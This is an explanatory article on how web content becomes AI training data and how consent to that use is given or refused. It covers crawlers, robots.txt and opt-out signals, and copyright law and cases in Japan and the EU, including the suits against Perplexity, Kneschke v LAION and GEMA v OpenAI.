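# Consent to AI training data: how the rules in Japan, the EU and the US shape what models learn and who controls it

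## What does consent to AI training mean, and how is it given or refused?

Consent to AI training is permission for a developer to copy a work, such as an article, a photograph or a piece of code, and use the copy to build an AI model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when they learn to predict text from a very large collection. Much of that text comes from web pages, mostly written without AI training in mind. Whether a developer needs permission, and from whom, depends on copyright law, the signals that websites publish for automated visitors, technical barriers and contracts. Together these form a consent regime, which is different in Japan, the European Union and the United States.

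### How a news article becomes training data

The first step in training a model on a news article is usually for a crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, to reach the newspaper's site. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Many developers instead start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 to give researchers free copies of the web. Its crawler, CCBot, prioritises pages near the centre of the web's network of links. It also copies only a sample of each site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so it may miss the article. The Common Crawl archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. In a 2024 Mozilla Foundation count cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

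Raw web crawls need filtering because most of their text is gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. Google researchers filtered the April 2019 crawl to make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which is widely used and is described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept only lines that ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, which would remove most headlines and bylines from a news article. They deleted any page with fewer than five sentences, a word from a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which is a sign of stray program code. They also kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once, so a news agency report printed by fifty newspapers would be reduced to roughly one copy. C4's filters also dropped lines with "terms-of-use" or cookie-policy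 statements, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), an account of a later corpus, so a line forbidding reuse could be removed while the article above it stayed.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the April 2019 crawl remained in C4. The crawl's English pages came to 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. C4 kept 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, or a third of the pages and about a ninth of the text. News sites such as the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were among the best represented. Crawled pages often lack information about who wrote the text, which makes it hard to document a corpus by author.

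Newer datasets follow the same steps on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers started from 104 Common Crawl releases, spanning mid-2013 to late 2024, and removed 76% of the pool with rule-based filters. An article that CCBot copied in 2014 could therefore end up in a model released in 2025, regardless of what the newspaper had decided about AI in the meantime.

Training then turns the text into weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. C4's makers trained a baseline model with about 220 million weights. Their program hid parts of the text, had the model fill the gaps, and adjusted the weights to improve its guesses. It did this in 524,288 rounds of about 65,000 tokens each. A thousand-token article would take up about one sixty-fifth of a single round. The finished model contains no file that corresponds to the article. Any influence the article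 had is spread across weights that every other text also changed, although models sometimes memorise a passage closely enough to reproduce it.

### Copyright law

Crawling, archiving and filtering all make copies, and copyright law regulates copying. By default, the owner can forbid it, but legislatures and courts have made exceptions. A text and data mining (TDM) exception allows people to copy works for automated analysis without the owner's permission. The US defence of fair use allows some unlicensed copying, which judges assess case by case.

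An exception can also cancel an owner's refusal. Open Future's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) points out that EU law has an exception for research that neither a contract nor a technical measure can override. A newspaper's terms of service might therefore bind a company but not a university making the same copy.

### Site signals

The main signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, when the worry was crawlers wandering over an entire site, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. A newspaper's file might look like this:

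```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The first line starts a group of rules for every crawler the file does not name. The second is a request that those crawlers stay out of any address beginning with /search/. They may visit everything else, because the standard allows access to any page that matches no rule. The next two lines start a group for GPTBot and CCBot, and "Disallow: /" closes the whole site to both, since every address on it begins with a slash. The last two lines allow OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search, to visit the whole site.

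A crawler with its own group of rules ignores the general group, so OAI-SearchBot may also enter /search/, which the newspaper probably did not intend. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, isn't named in the file, so it may copy every article.

A robots.txt file does not physically stop crawlers, and they do not always comply with it. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the standard for these files, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Under the standard, a crawler may take anything from a site that has no robots.txt file. It must assume that the whole site is closed only if the server breaks down.

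Refusing by name also obliges the owner to know the names. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of 14,000 web domains, found that 4.5% of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, and left ClaudeBot free to enter. Several groups have therefore proposed signals that name a use instead of a crawler:

- Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals, which let an owner answer separately for search, AI training and AI outputs, as Digiday reported. Most crawlers do not yet read them, according to specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt*.
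- A draft in the Internet Engineering Task Force, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), would let a site add "train-ai=n" to robots.txt or send it along with each page. That draft had lapsed by August 2026, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*.
- On October 30, 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft backed a shared robots.txt entry, `__usage_ai-training`, with which a site could refuse training by all participating companies at once. OpenAI had not yet put it into effect in early November, and Search Engine World advised site owners to keep their GPTBot rules until it did.

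### Technical barriers

Koster and colleagues recommend a security measure, such as a login, for real control. Newspapers already have paywalls. Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray* describes tools that Cloudflare sells for the same purpose: firewall rules against particular crawlers, a setting that blocks AI crawlers by default, and a scheme for charging them per visit. A firewall rule that looks for the name "GPTBot" in a request only works if the crawler gives its real name.

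People also disagree about whether paywalls have kept crawlers out. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive contains millions of paywalled articles. Common Crawl's executive director replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that its crawler, CCBot, does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls.

### Contracts

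Terms of service are an agreement between a website and its users, written in ordinary language, so they can include distinctions that robots.txt cannot. A newspaper can permit academic use but forbid commercial use, or forbid anyone to build a competing product from its articles. However, crawlers cannot easily read the terms, and Longpre and colleagues note that most ignore them, though the terms may give the owner grounds to sue. Longpre and colleagues also found many sites whose terms did not match their robots.txt. Some prohibited crawling in their terms without a matching robots.txt rule, and others restricted crawlers in robots.txt but had no terms. A developer who wants to respect the owner's wishes then has to guess which to follow.

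Rights holders usually give consent through a licence. A publisher can sell one to a single developer, or an author can attach an open licence to their work, such as a Creative Commons licence, which grants permission in advance to anyone who meets its conditions.

### What silence means

In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites, about 13% had robots.txt rules for named AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Whether the other sites count as consenting to AI training depends almost entirely on the default.

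If the law requires no permission, the developer may use the article whether the owner refuses or says nothing. If the law allows use unless the owner refuses, silence counts as consent. This is an opt-out system, and robots.txt has the same default. If the law forbids use without the owner's permission, silence counts as refusal, so the developer has to find the owner and ask. A country can apply different defaults to different uses.

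Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about whether putting content online amounts to consent to its being copied. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected content and delete what it already held. The trade body argued in its letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). A few months earlier, Skrenta, of Common Crawl, had taken nearly the opposite view, telling The Atlantic that publishers who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there.

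Asking owners first is hardly practical for a corpus like C4, which has 365 million documents, often with no author's name. But an opt-out assumes that owners knew there was something to refuse, and that assumption is weak for C4. Its pages date from April 2019, and OpenAI introduced GPTBot only in 2023. A newspaper could have blocked CCBot in 2019, but would have needed unusual foresight to see this as a decision about chatbots. Much of what people call consent to training is the absence of a refusal, often from before anyone had raised the question. Longpre and colleagues explicitly do not treat a site's earlier lack of restrictions as consent.

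### The site owner is often not the author

Only a website's operator can edit its robots.txt file, write its terms or put up a paywall. A freelance reporter whose article appears on a newspaper's site can't do any of these things, and neither can someone who posts on a forum. The operator's choice can therefore differ from what the writers want, including when a site refuses training that some of them would have welcomed. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites hosting mainly their users' content supply about 28% of the tokens in C4 and close to 40% in two other public corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, though with wide margins of error.

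If another site reposts a newspaper's article, the newspaper's refusal does not cover the copy, and deduplication may keep the copy instead of the original. OpenAI conceded in a 2024 position paper that robots.txt is an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. That year it promised a tool called Media Manager, which would have let creators exclude particular works wherever they appeared. According to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), the company had not released the tool seven months later, and one former employee doubted that it had been a priority.

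### Training, search and retrieval

A newspaper's refusal of AI training may not cover other uses of its articles. Search engines index articles so that they can list them in results. In retrieval, an AI system fetches documents when a user asks a question, so that the model can use them in its answer. This lets a model summarise an article it never trained on.

OpenAI has a separate program for each purpose. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question requires it. The settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot are independent, so the newspaper in the example above stays visible in ChatGPT search while refusing training. For ChatGPT-User, OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person started the visit. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation included ChatGPT-User among the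 programs that robots.txt covered, according to PPC Land.

A site can disallow the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep its content from improving Google's Gemini models, with no effect on its search ranking, according to Nuxt SEO's software documentation. Sites that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, used to have to leave Google search altogether. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to give publishers effective control over how generative AI uses their search content (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Sites that opt out of the summaries keep their place in ordinary results, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*. Search Engine Journal reports that the order also requires an opt-out from training. The main obligations took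 effect on December 3, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Why a refusal rarely works backwards

All of these controls work best if they are in place before a crawler visits. Common Crawl does not alter its archive files after publishing them, and Skrenta says that editing them would break their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but the old files still contain them. Tobitt writes that The New York Times and a Danish rights group had both obtained promises of removal, yet The Atlantic found their articles still available in November 2025.

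Even a complete deletion there would not remove the article from datasets that others have already built. Longpre and colleagues count at least 100,000 downloads each for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and no one can recall those copies. Removing the article's influence from a trained model is even harder, because a developer cannot look up which weights came from it and delete them. The sure way to do it is to take the article out of the dataset and retrain the model from scratch, at close to the full cost of the original run.

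## What does Japanese law allow, and where does it stop?

Japanese law lets developers copy almost any work to train a model without asking the owner, and an owner who objects usually cannot stop them. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act sets this rule, which covers companies as well as universities. It does not apply if the developer wants the model to reproduce particular works, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japanese courts have barely begun to interpret these limits. The main guide, which does not bind the courts, is the *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*. A legal subcommittee of the Cultural Council, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, published it on March 15, 2024.

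### What Article 30-4 permits

Article 30-4, the exception that covers training, lets people use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. The translation comes from *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* by Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University who sat on the subcommittee.

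Enjoyment here means satisfying an intellectual or emotional want by reading, watching or listening to the work. Lawmakers reasoned that copyright protects an owner's chance to charge people who want that satisfaction. An engineer who copies a painting to test a new printer isn't seeking that satisfaction, so the painter loses no sale. The article lists data analysis as a typical non-enjoyment purpose and defines it as extracting, comparing or classifying elements of a large number of works. Training a model fits that definition. Courts would judge a developer's purpose by how it used the work and what led up to the use, as well as by the developer's own account.

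The limit "to the extent considered necessary" is weak. The subcommittee took the view that copying a huge number of works is not excessive in itself, because machine learning needs a great deal of data.

In 2009, Japan became the first country to pass a copyright exception for data analysis, according to Ueno. It let people record or adapt works for computer analysis, except for databases made for analysts. The legislature replaced it with Article 30-4 in 2018, and the new rule took effect on January 1, 2019. A government panel had considered a general clause like US fair use but preferred several exceptions, graded by how much each use might harm copyright owners. Article 30-4 covers uses that normally do them no harm. Its words "in any way" also make it broader than the 2009 exception, so a developer can now pass a training set on to others.

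Japan's exception lacks several conditions found elsewhere. Unlike EU law, it doesn't let owners opt out of commercial data mining or require the miner to have lawful access to the work. It also treats commercial and non-commercial users alike, whereas the UK's exception excludes commercial analysis. In *Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi Sue Perplexity*, a law firm newsletter, Ota and Sasaki (2025) conclude that Article 30-4 would cover even analysis of articles taken from behind a paywall or music from a pirated CD. Singapore's law explicitly excludes people who bypass a paywall. Bypassing one in Japan might still break other laws, such as the one against unauthorised computer access.

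The subcommittee concluded that an owner's objection does not by itself take a work outside the exception, because such exceptions exist to allow use without the owner's permission. A newspaper that prints "no AI training" under every article therefore does not change its position under copyright law.

### Training a model to reproduce particular works

A developer who copies works for several purposes loses the exception if even one of them is enjoyment. Suppose a company copies a manga artist's drawings along with millions of other images to train a general image model. Article 30-4 covers those copies. If the company then trains the model further on the artist's drawings alone, to make it output all or part of them, the exception does not cover the copies made for the extra training. The subcommittee's example is deliberate overfitting, which means intentionally training a model on certain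 works until it reproduces them.

The answer is less clear if the company wants output that is strongly influenced by the artist but doesn't copy the artist's works. Copyright does not protect style, which the law treats as an idea. But the subcommittee pointed out that one artist's works may share creative expression as well as style, and copyright does protect that expression. If the company intends to output it, it needs permission.

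The test is the purpose at the time of copying, which an outsider can rarely see. An owner will mostly have to infer it from the model's outputs. Under the *General Understanding*, occasional outputs that resemble a training work are normally not enough evidence. Remarkably frequent ones can count, but not if they come from users who were trying to get copies. The December 2023 draft did not include the word "remarkably". The subcommittee added it after Ueno objected that developers might otherwise feel obliged to prevent any frequent resemblance.

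Some lawyers think even this limit goes too far. The article lists data analysis as a non-enjoyment use, so they argue that analysis can never have an enjoyment purpose. Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable, because the Act has a separate rule, Article 47-5, for analysis whose results show people parts of the works.

### Retrieval and minor uses

Article 47-5 matters most for retrieval. A service that answers questions from news articles might first copy them into a database, often as vectors, lists of numbers that help a program find relevant passages. Article 30-4 does not cover this copying if its purpose is to output the articles' creative expression, but may cover it if the purpose is to output only the facts.

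Article 47-5 allows a search or analysis service to show minor parts of works along with its results. Whether a part is minor depends on how much of the work appears, what share of the whole that is, and how precisely the service displays it. Ueno gives the example of a plagiarism checker that shows the passages matching a student's essay. The service may also make the copies it needs to prepare for such uses, including those in its database. But the excerpt must be incidental to the result, so a service whose main product is the text of other people's articles does not qualify. A service that shows more than a minor part generally needs permission.

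### Harm to the owner's market

Under the proviso to Article 30-4, even a developer with no enjoyment purpose loses the exception if the copying would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The subcommittee's test is whether the use competes with the owner's market for the work or blocks a future one.

The accepted example of a use that falls under the proviso is copying a database for analysis without paying, when the owner sells it for that purpose, because the developer takes what the owner is selling. The subcommittee extended this to a publisher that puts articles on its website and also sells access to them through an API, which lets programs request data in an organised form. A developer who copies the same collection from the web pages to avoid paying may fall under the proviso.

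Robots.txt comes in here. It has no effect on Article 30-4 by itself, but the subcommittee thought that the exception may fail when all of the following are true:

- The site uses robots.txt, a login or a similar measure to keep AI training crawlers out.
- That measure and the owner's record, such as past sales or licences of databases, suggest that the owner plans to sell a database that includes the site's material.
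- The developer gets around the measure and collects so much of the site that it is in effect copying the database.

Blocking several of the main AI crawlers also counts as evidence of a planned sale, so the site does not have to name every one. The subcommittee mentioned The New York Times and the Financial Times, which block AI crawlers and sell licences for data mining.

The database rule is narrow. Ueno stresses that it applies only if the database's maker was creative in selecting or arranging the contents, and the crawl copies that creative selection or arrangement. For a newspaper, the creative part would be its choice of which events to write about. Even then, the newspaper could sue only over the database, not over the individual articles. A freelance illustrator with no database to sell gets nothing from the rule. Ueno worries that the Agency for Cultural Affairs' *AI and Copyright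 Checklist & Guidance* (2024) will mislead people, since it says owners can legally prevent training by selling their works as a training database.

Others thought the subcommittee should not have addressed the question. Meiji University's comment on the draft (2024) objected that nobody had yet brought such a case, and that courts should decide these cases on their facts.

The subcommittee also disagreed about style. An image model could produce so many pictures in an illustrator's style that clients stop hiring the illustrator. The prevailing view was that the proviso does not cover this harm as long as the pictures do not share the originals' creative expression. "A certain number" of opinions held that it does. Ueno sides with the prevailing view, partly because the minority view could discourage people from developing specialised models. The prevailing view is a reasonable reading of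 copyright law, but it leaves out the harm that many illustrators fear most.

### Pirate sites, remedies and contracts

The subcommittee urged developers to strictly avoid sites they know host pirated copies, but it did not conclude that collecting data from them puts the copying outside Article 30-4. If the model later produces infringing material, a court is more likely to hold a developer that used such sites responsible. Some participants also wanted knowing use of pirated copies to weigh in favour of applying the proviso. The subcommittee was lenient partly because developers often cannot tell whether an online copy is legal. It suggested that copyright owners send developers lists of known pirate sites.

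If no exception applies, training copies infringe copyright. The copyright owner can ask for an injunction, and for damages if the developer was at least negligent. Intentional infringement can also be a crime. If the developer is likely to use the dataset again, a court could order it to remove the work. The subcommittee did not expect courts to order the destruction of a finished model in most cases, because a model is usually not a copy of the works it learned from. It made an exception for a model that is highly likely to produce output similar to those works.

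Contracts give owners a claim separate from copyright. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by Japanese lawyers, a developer who agrees to a site's terms or uses its API can be liable for breaking a ban on scraping, even if copyright law allows it. The owner has to show that a contract exists, which is harder if a crawler simply copied an open page.

### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

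Three Japanese newspaper groups are suing Perplexity, a US company whose search service answers questions with AI-written summaries of web pages. Three companies in one of those groups, the Yomiuri, sued in the Tokyo District Court on August 7, 2025 (The Star, *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles*, 2025). They want Perplexity to stop using their articles and pay about ¥2.17 billion. Ota and Sasaki report that the claim covers 119,467 articles at ¥16,500 each, which makes up most of that sum. The Yomiuri is also claiming lost advertising revenue, because readers who get an answer from Perplexity may not visit the Yomiuri's site.

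Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued Perplexity on August 26, 2025. Each wants an injunction and ¥2.2 billion, or about $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). They allege that Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files and used articles that Nikkei reserves for paying subscribers. They also accuse it of unfair competition for citing them as the source of false information.

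Perplexity disputes the claims in both cases, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) and its entry on the Yomiuri suit. The suits were still pending in early September 2026, when Chambers updated its guide.

The guide expresses hope for a ruling on the proviso. But the newspapers complain mainly about copying articles to answer users' questions, so the court could decide the cases on Article 47-5, or on whether Perplexity had an enjoyment purpose, and leave pretraining unsettled. If the court follows the *General Understanding*, the robots.txt allegation would not be enough by itself. The newspapers would have to connect it to a database that they sell or plan to sell.

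### What the government proposed in 2026

In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Copyright Agency Updates AI Guidance* reported that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had revised the *General Understanding* and signalled closer scrutiny of outputs that substitute for a particular creator's style. The report relied on secondary analysis, and little evidence supports its claim. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026*, the government's annual plan published on June 12, 2026, still cites only the March 2024 version. Chambers does not mention a revision either.

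The plan's chapter on AI does not propose changing Article 30-4. To get creators paid, the Agency for Cultural Affairs will run trials over several years in which owners supply their works as data for a fee. The government also wants to encourage creators and AI companies to share information about licensing.

The plan is more tentative on crawling, where it only directs three government bodies, including the Fair Trade Commission, to study whether AI summary services should disclose their crawlers' names and obey robots.txt. It also provided for a code on transparency and intellectual property, which the government published in August as a voluntary Principles-Code. For now, owners may be paid by companies that choose to buy, but they have no new right to refuse.

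### Is Japan a "machine learning paradise"?

Ueno has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning" in print since 2017. He meant it as praise and applied it only to training, because the exception does not excuse infringing outputs.

Industry groups want to keep the exception. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2024) welcomed the draft *General Understanding* as extremely useful to businesses and wrote that many developers already respect robots.txt. The electronics industry association JEITA (2024) supported keeping the current law but asked for a clearer statement of which technologies the draft covered. Developers can copy freely under Article 30-4, but they have to judge for themselves whether extra training on a few works falls outside the exception.

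Creators' groups want more control. In October 2025, the Japan Cartoonists Association called for AI companies to get permission, disclose their training data and pay. The newspapers' association wants robots.txt to work as an opt-out. CODA, a trade body for Japanese content companies, makes a narrower request in its statement on generative AI and copyright (2026). It wants services that produce close lookalikes of existing works to stop training on its members' content without permission. CODA says that some services produce lookalikes of famous Japanese works even when the prompt is unrelated to them. If that happens often enough, it could help an owner argue that the developer had an enjoyment purpose all along.

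The label fits general pretraining well, because a company that trains a broad model on the open web in Japan needs no permission for most of what it copies and can ignore most refusals. An illustrator who wants to stay out of general pretraining has to rely on a technical barrier such as a login, because copyright law will probably not help. The label fits much less well for a model built to imitate one artist, or for a search service that repeats the news.

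## How does the EU's opt-out system work?

In the European Union, a company may copy works to train a model if it has lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. For web pages, an opt-out usually has to be in a form that software can read. Universities and other research organisations may copy works even if the rights holder objects. Both rules come from *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) on copyright. The directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and European courts disagree about which opt-outs count and how far the rules cover training. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering its first case on generative AI and had not ruled by early December 2026.

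### The two exceptions

National governments must write an EU directive's rules into their own law. Articles 3 and 4 require each member state to have an exception for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
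| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| How long the miner may keep copies | As long as the research needs them, including for checking results, with suitable security | As long as the mining needs them |
| Can the rights holder refuse? | No, and a contract term against mining is unenforceable | Yes |

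Lawful access covers a subscription, an open licence and anything a site shows to the public for free. A developer who gets around a paywall therefore cannot rely on either exception.

Article 3 covers bodies that are nonprofit or have a public-interest mission. A research institute does not qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that governments need not make researchers pay rights holders, because lawmakers expected the harm to them to be small. Article 4 covers many more users, but rights holders can opt out.

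If a newspaper puts its articles online for free and says nothing about AI, a company may copy them for training. If the newspaper then adds a valid opt-out, the company needs a licence for further copying, but a university doing research does not. If the newspaper puts the articles behind a paywall, the university needs a subscription.

The time limit on copies is vague. Article 4 of the directive lets a miner keep them "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". A company that saves its training set for its next model could argue that the mining has not finished. The directive also doesn't address opt-outs made after the copying. Loading the data for another training run makes new copies, so a cautious developer would check for opt-outs again before each run.

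### What counts as machine-readable?

To opt out under Article 4, rights holders must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Section 44b of Germany's Copyright Act is stricter, making an opt-out for online works valid only if it is machine-readable.

In the main case on this rule, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for downloading one of his photographs. LAION published a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions for training AI. The dataset contains links to the images, not the images themselves, but LAION downloaded each one to check that it matched its description. Kneschke's photograph came from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The prohibition was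 written in ordinary English in the site's terms.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on September 27, 2024, because its download fell under the research exception, which allows no opt-out. According to the translation in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the court held that making a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies later use it. A nonprofit can therefore collect images whose owners have refused commercial mining. But a company that trains on the dataset makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis for them.

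The court did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out from commercial mining, but it suggested they might be, Law360 reported. It reasoned that AI can now understand ordinary language, and that it would be odd to let developers build such systems from other people's texts without expecting them to use the systems to read an opt-out.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025 but disagreed on this point. According to Freshfields, it held that both exceptions covered the download and that the agency's opt-out had no effect because it was not machine-readable. The court applied the technological standard of 2021, when LAION downloaded the photo, and found that Kneschke had not shown that software of the time could reliably act on such a sentence. Nägele, Henn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*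 that neither court decided how the law treats training a model on the dataset. Kneschke's case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

Courts in other countries also disagree. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* compares two rulings that were not about AI training. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that automated systems must be able to detect and process an opt-out in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a policy on a public web page as a valid opt-out. The same sentence on a website could therefore be a valid opt-out in Denmark but not in the Netherlands.

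Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, where he advises the judges before they rule, has since suggested a compromise. In an opinion of November 3, 2026, he names robots.txt as a common way to opt out and accepts Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out for Gemini. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he thinks terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. Under that test, a plain-language refusal that had no effect in 2021 might be valid now. Today's language models can easily read terms of use, but a court would have to decide whether to expect a crawler to run such a model on every site it visits.

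The shared robots.txt entry that AI companies backed in October 2026 would avoid much of this uncertainty. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the technical draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It would let a site refuse training in general but allow it for one folder, such as its press releases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* that, under the draft, a rule blocking every crawler does not count as refusing training. An EU court could still treat such a rule as an opt-out from mining, since it tells all crawlers to stay out.

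The companies' support is voluntary, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers still depend on companies to honour the entry. But in the EU, if a court accepts the entry as a valid opt-out, a developer that ignores it loses the Article 4 exception, even if it never promised to comply. The rights holder would still have to discover the copying and sue.

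Companies can also change which signals they recognise. On March 1, 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, according to Rijo (2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Sites that rely on these tags will need a different signal to stay opted out.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires developers to show how they look for opt-outs, which the copyright directive does not. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. This includes providers who release their models openly. The policy must cover how they find and honour opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The duty took effect on August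 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this duty into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it
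- crawl only content they can lawfully access, without getting around paywalls, and avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe recognise as persistent commercial pirates
- obey robots.txt, along with other machine-readable opt-outs that a standards body has adopted or that rights holders widely use
- take proportionate steps to keep their models from producing infringing copies
- name a contact person and accept complaints from rights holders.

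The crawling commitments apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. They barely cover ready-made datasets such as C4, which may contain pages whose owners opted out after the crawl. The Act's own duty is not limited to crawling.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can request documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An author who wants compensation has to sue under copyright law, because the fines do not compensate authors.

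The Commission began consulting on opt-out methods in December 2025 to list the ones that signatories should recognise. The matter was still unsettled in autumn 2026. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026), its submission to a further consultation on copyright, that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It wants the EU to develop a standard and a central registry of opt-outs. A registry could help authors whose work appears on other people's sites, because an opt-out could apply to the work itself instead of to a web address.

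Technology companies worry that the Commission will choose ineffective opt-out methods. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), published by an industry group's policy project, warns that mandating such methods would make AI development harder and more expensive, and argues for international standards instead. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, also asks for standardised machine-readable opt-outs. The two sides agree that developers and rights holders need a common standard, but disagree about how many kinds of opt-out a developer should have to look for.

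*Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was also asking publishers in the summer whether Google's separate opt-out for AI search was useful. That inquiry did not concern training.

### GEMA v OpenAI: when a model memorises a song

An opt-out matters only if the exception covers what the developer is doing. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the exception does not cover a model that memorises song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

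OpenAI replied that its models store no particular training text, only what they have learned from all of it, and that users are responsible for the answers they request. The court disagreed on both points. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced. Copyright law covers copies in any form, so it did not matter to the court that the lyrics were spread across the models' weights. The court found infringement both in the models and in their answers.

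The judges found that the mining exception covers copying lyrics to assemble a training set, but not training that leaves the lyrics in the model, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. They reasoned that mining is harmless to authors because it only extracts information. A model that can reproduce a song contains the song itself, which the author could otherwise license.

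This would also weaken the opt-out system, because a developer would need a licence for any work its model memorises, even if the author had never objected. Developers can't tell beforehand exactly which works a model will memorise. The Japanese subcommittee was more lenient about finished models, which it thought were usually not copies.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also upheld claims for information and damages, but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court acknowledged that removing text from a trained model is difficult but left it to OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests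 that OpenAI could do this by filtering answers, buying licences or retraining later models.

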